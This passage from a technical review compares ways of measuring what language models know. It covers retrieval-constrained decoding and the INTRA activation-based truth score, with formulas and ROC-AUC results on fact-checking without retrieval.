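Constrained decoding can help when the test asks for a name rather than a verdict. A model might call the Slovak capital "Pressburg", its old German name, and lose the point because the answer key has only "Bratislava". El Hamdani, Haffoudhi and colleagues (2025) tried to remove such errors in *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models*. Their software lets the model write only names from a list of known entities, with one spelling for each.

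On general-knowledge questions, the list raised Llama-3.1-70B's F1 score from 32.3% to 46.0%. The 8B version scored 33.0% with the list, slightly more than the 70B version scored without it. Scores from ordinary text can evidently miss a lot of what a model has learned.

Some of the gain may have other causes, though. The list shows the model which kinds of answer are possible and excludes "I don't know", so a model that would have declined to answer has to name something. Some forced answers will be right because of partial recall, and a few by luck. Whether partial recall counts as knowledge depends on the purpose of the test. The method also needs a complete list, because the model can't give a correct answer that isn't on it.

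CaseFacts includes a list of case names, which Putta and colleagues gave GPT-4o. If the software allowed only those names as answers, no reply would be unreadable. CaseFacts could then test whether a model can identify the decision behind a claim, but not whether it can judge the claim.

### A truth score from inside the model

Vazhentsev and colleagues describe a task they call fact-checking without retrieval, in which the model does not generate an answer. The input is a single claim from any source, and the output is a score between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability that the claim is true. The method may use only the text of the claim and the model's internal computations as it processes that text.

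The simplest such score is the probability the model assigns to the words of the claim. "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" is more likely than "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome", and the difference reflects something the model has learned. But a true sentence about an obscure person also gets a low probability, because the name is rare. In tests on subjects of varying popularity, this score failed on claims about the least popular ones.

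Vazhentsev and colleagues propose a method called INTRA, which reads the activations instead. It first combines the activations of all the claim's tokens into one summary for each layer:

hₗ(y) = Σᵢ αₗᵢ × hₗ(yᵢ)

αₗᵢ = exp(θ · hₗ(yᵢ)) ÷ Σₖ exp(θ · hₗ(yₖ))

In these formulas, y is the claim, yᵢ is its i-th token, and hₗ(yᵢ) is that token's activations at layer l. The weights αₗᵢ add up to 1 across the claim's tokens. The learned vector θ determines these weights, so an informative token can count for more than a filler word.

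A simple classifier then turns each layer's summary into a probability that the claim is true:

pₗ = σ(W · hₗ(y))

Here W is another trained list of numbers, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Finally, INTRA combines the layers:

INTRA(y) = Σₗ βₗ × q(pₗ) + b

The function q puts the probabilities from different layers on a common scale, and training sets the weights βₗ and the constant b. The sum covers only the middle third of the model's layers (11 to 22 in Llama 3.1 8B) because the earlier and later layers carry less useful information about truth.

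Vazhentsev and colleagues compared 18 methods on three small open models, using nine datasets. The claims included template sentences about cities, statements by politicians, claims in 25 languages and sentences from long model-written texts. The researchers trained INTRA and most of the other classifiers on only one dataset, so the other eight tested whether the methods work on unfamiliar material.

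The table gives the average ROC-AUC for some of the methods, in percent. ROC-AUC is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen true claim as more credible than a randomly chosen false one, so random guessing would score about 50.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B | Phi-4-mini | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTRA | 77.7 | 72.8 | 69.5 | 73.3 |
| Sheeps, another trained classifier | 75.0 | 71.6 | 69.4 | 72.0 |
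| Score that the model writes | 74.7 | 72.2 | 69.1 | 72.0 |
| Probability of the claim's words | 70.9 | 69.0 | 66.4 | 68.8 |
| Difference between average true and false activations | 71.4 | 58.7 | 73.3 | 67.8 |
| Score that the model writes after a web search | 77.7 | 78.2 | 76.5 | 77.5 |

INTRA has the best average of the methods that use these models without a search, though only by 1.3 points. On Llama, it performs as well as having the model write a score after a web search, but it falls 5.4 points short of that method on Ministral and 7 on Phi-4-mini, where a much simpler classifier also beats it. INTRA needs about a twentieth of the search-based method's computing time. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which Vazhentsev and colleagues included as a reference, reached 84.0 without a search. Using a more knowledgeable model made a bigger difference than using a better method with a small one.

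When models were asked to write a score for claims in languages other than English, up to 58% of attempts ended in a refusal or something similar. This is further evidence that non-answers can be very common in closed-book checking. It does not show that missing evidence causes them, because there is no comparison with attempts where the models had evidence, and the models may have had trouble with the languages.

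INTRA scores every one of those claims, but the scores are not necessarily reliable. In five languages with enough claims for a separate analysis, the best method for each language reached a ROC-AUC of only 59% to 71%. Users can't tell an unreliable score from a reliable one, whereas with a refusal they can at least see that the model has no answer.

ROC-AUC measures only how well a method ranks claims, so turning the scores into verdicts requires a cut-off above which a claim counts as "consistent". A cut-off that works for sentences about cities may not work for court decisions. These results therefore aren't directly comparable to accuracy figures from tests with written verdicts. Vazhentsev and colleagues also removed claims that were uncheckable without further context, such as those with unexplained pronouns. Many CaseFacts claims would be similarly hard to check, because the checker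 has to identify a case that the claim doesn't name.

To use INTRA, an evaluator needs labelled claims to train the classifiers and access to the model's activations, which rules out most commercial models. INTRA measures what a trained classifier can extract from the model, and the model may not use that information when it replies. If INTRA rates a claim as very probably true and the chat model writes that it does not know, both results can be correct. The INTRA score is useful to a researcher studying what training stored, or to a company that can build the score into its product, but a person using the ordinary chat model would still receive only the refusal.
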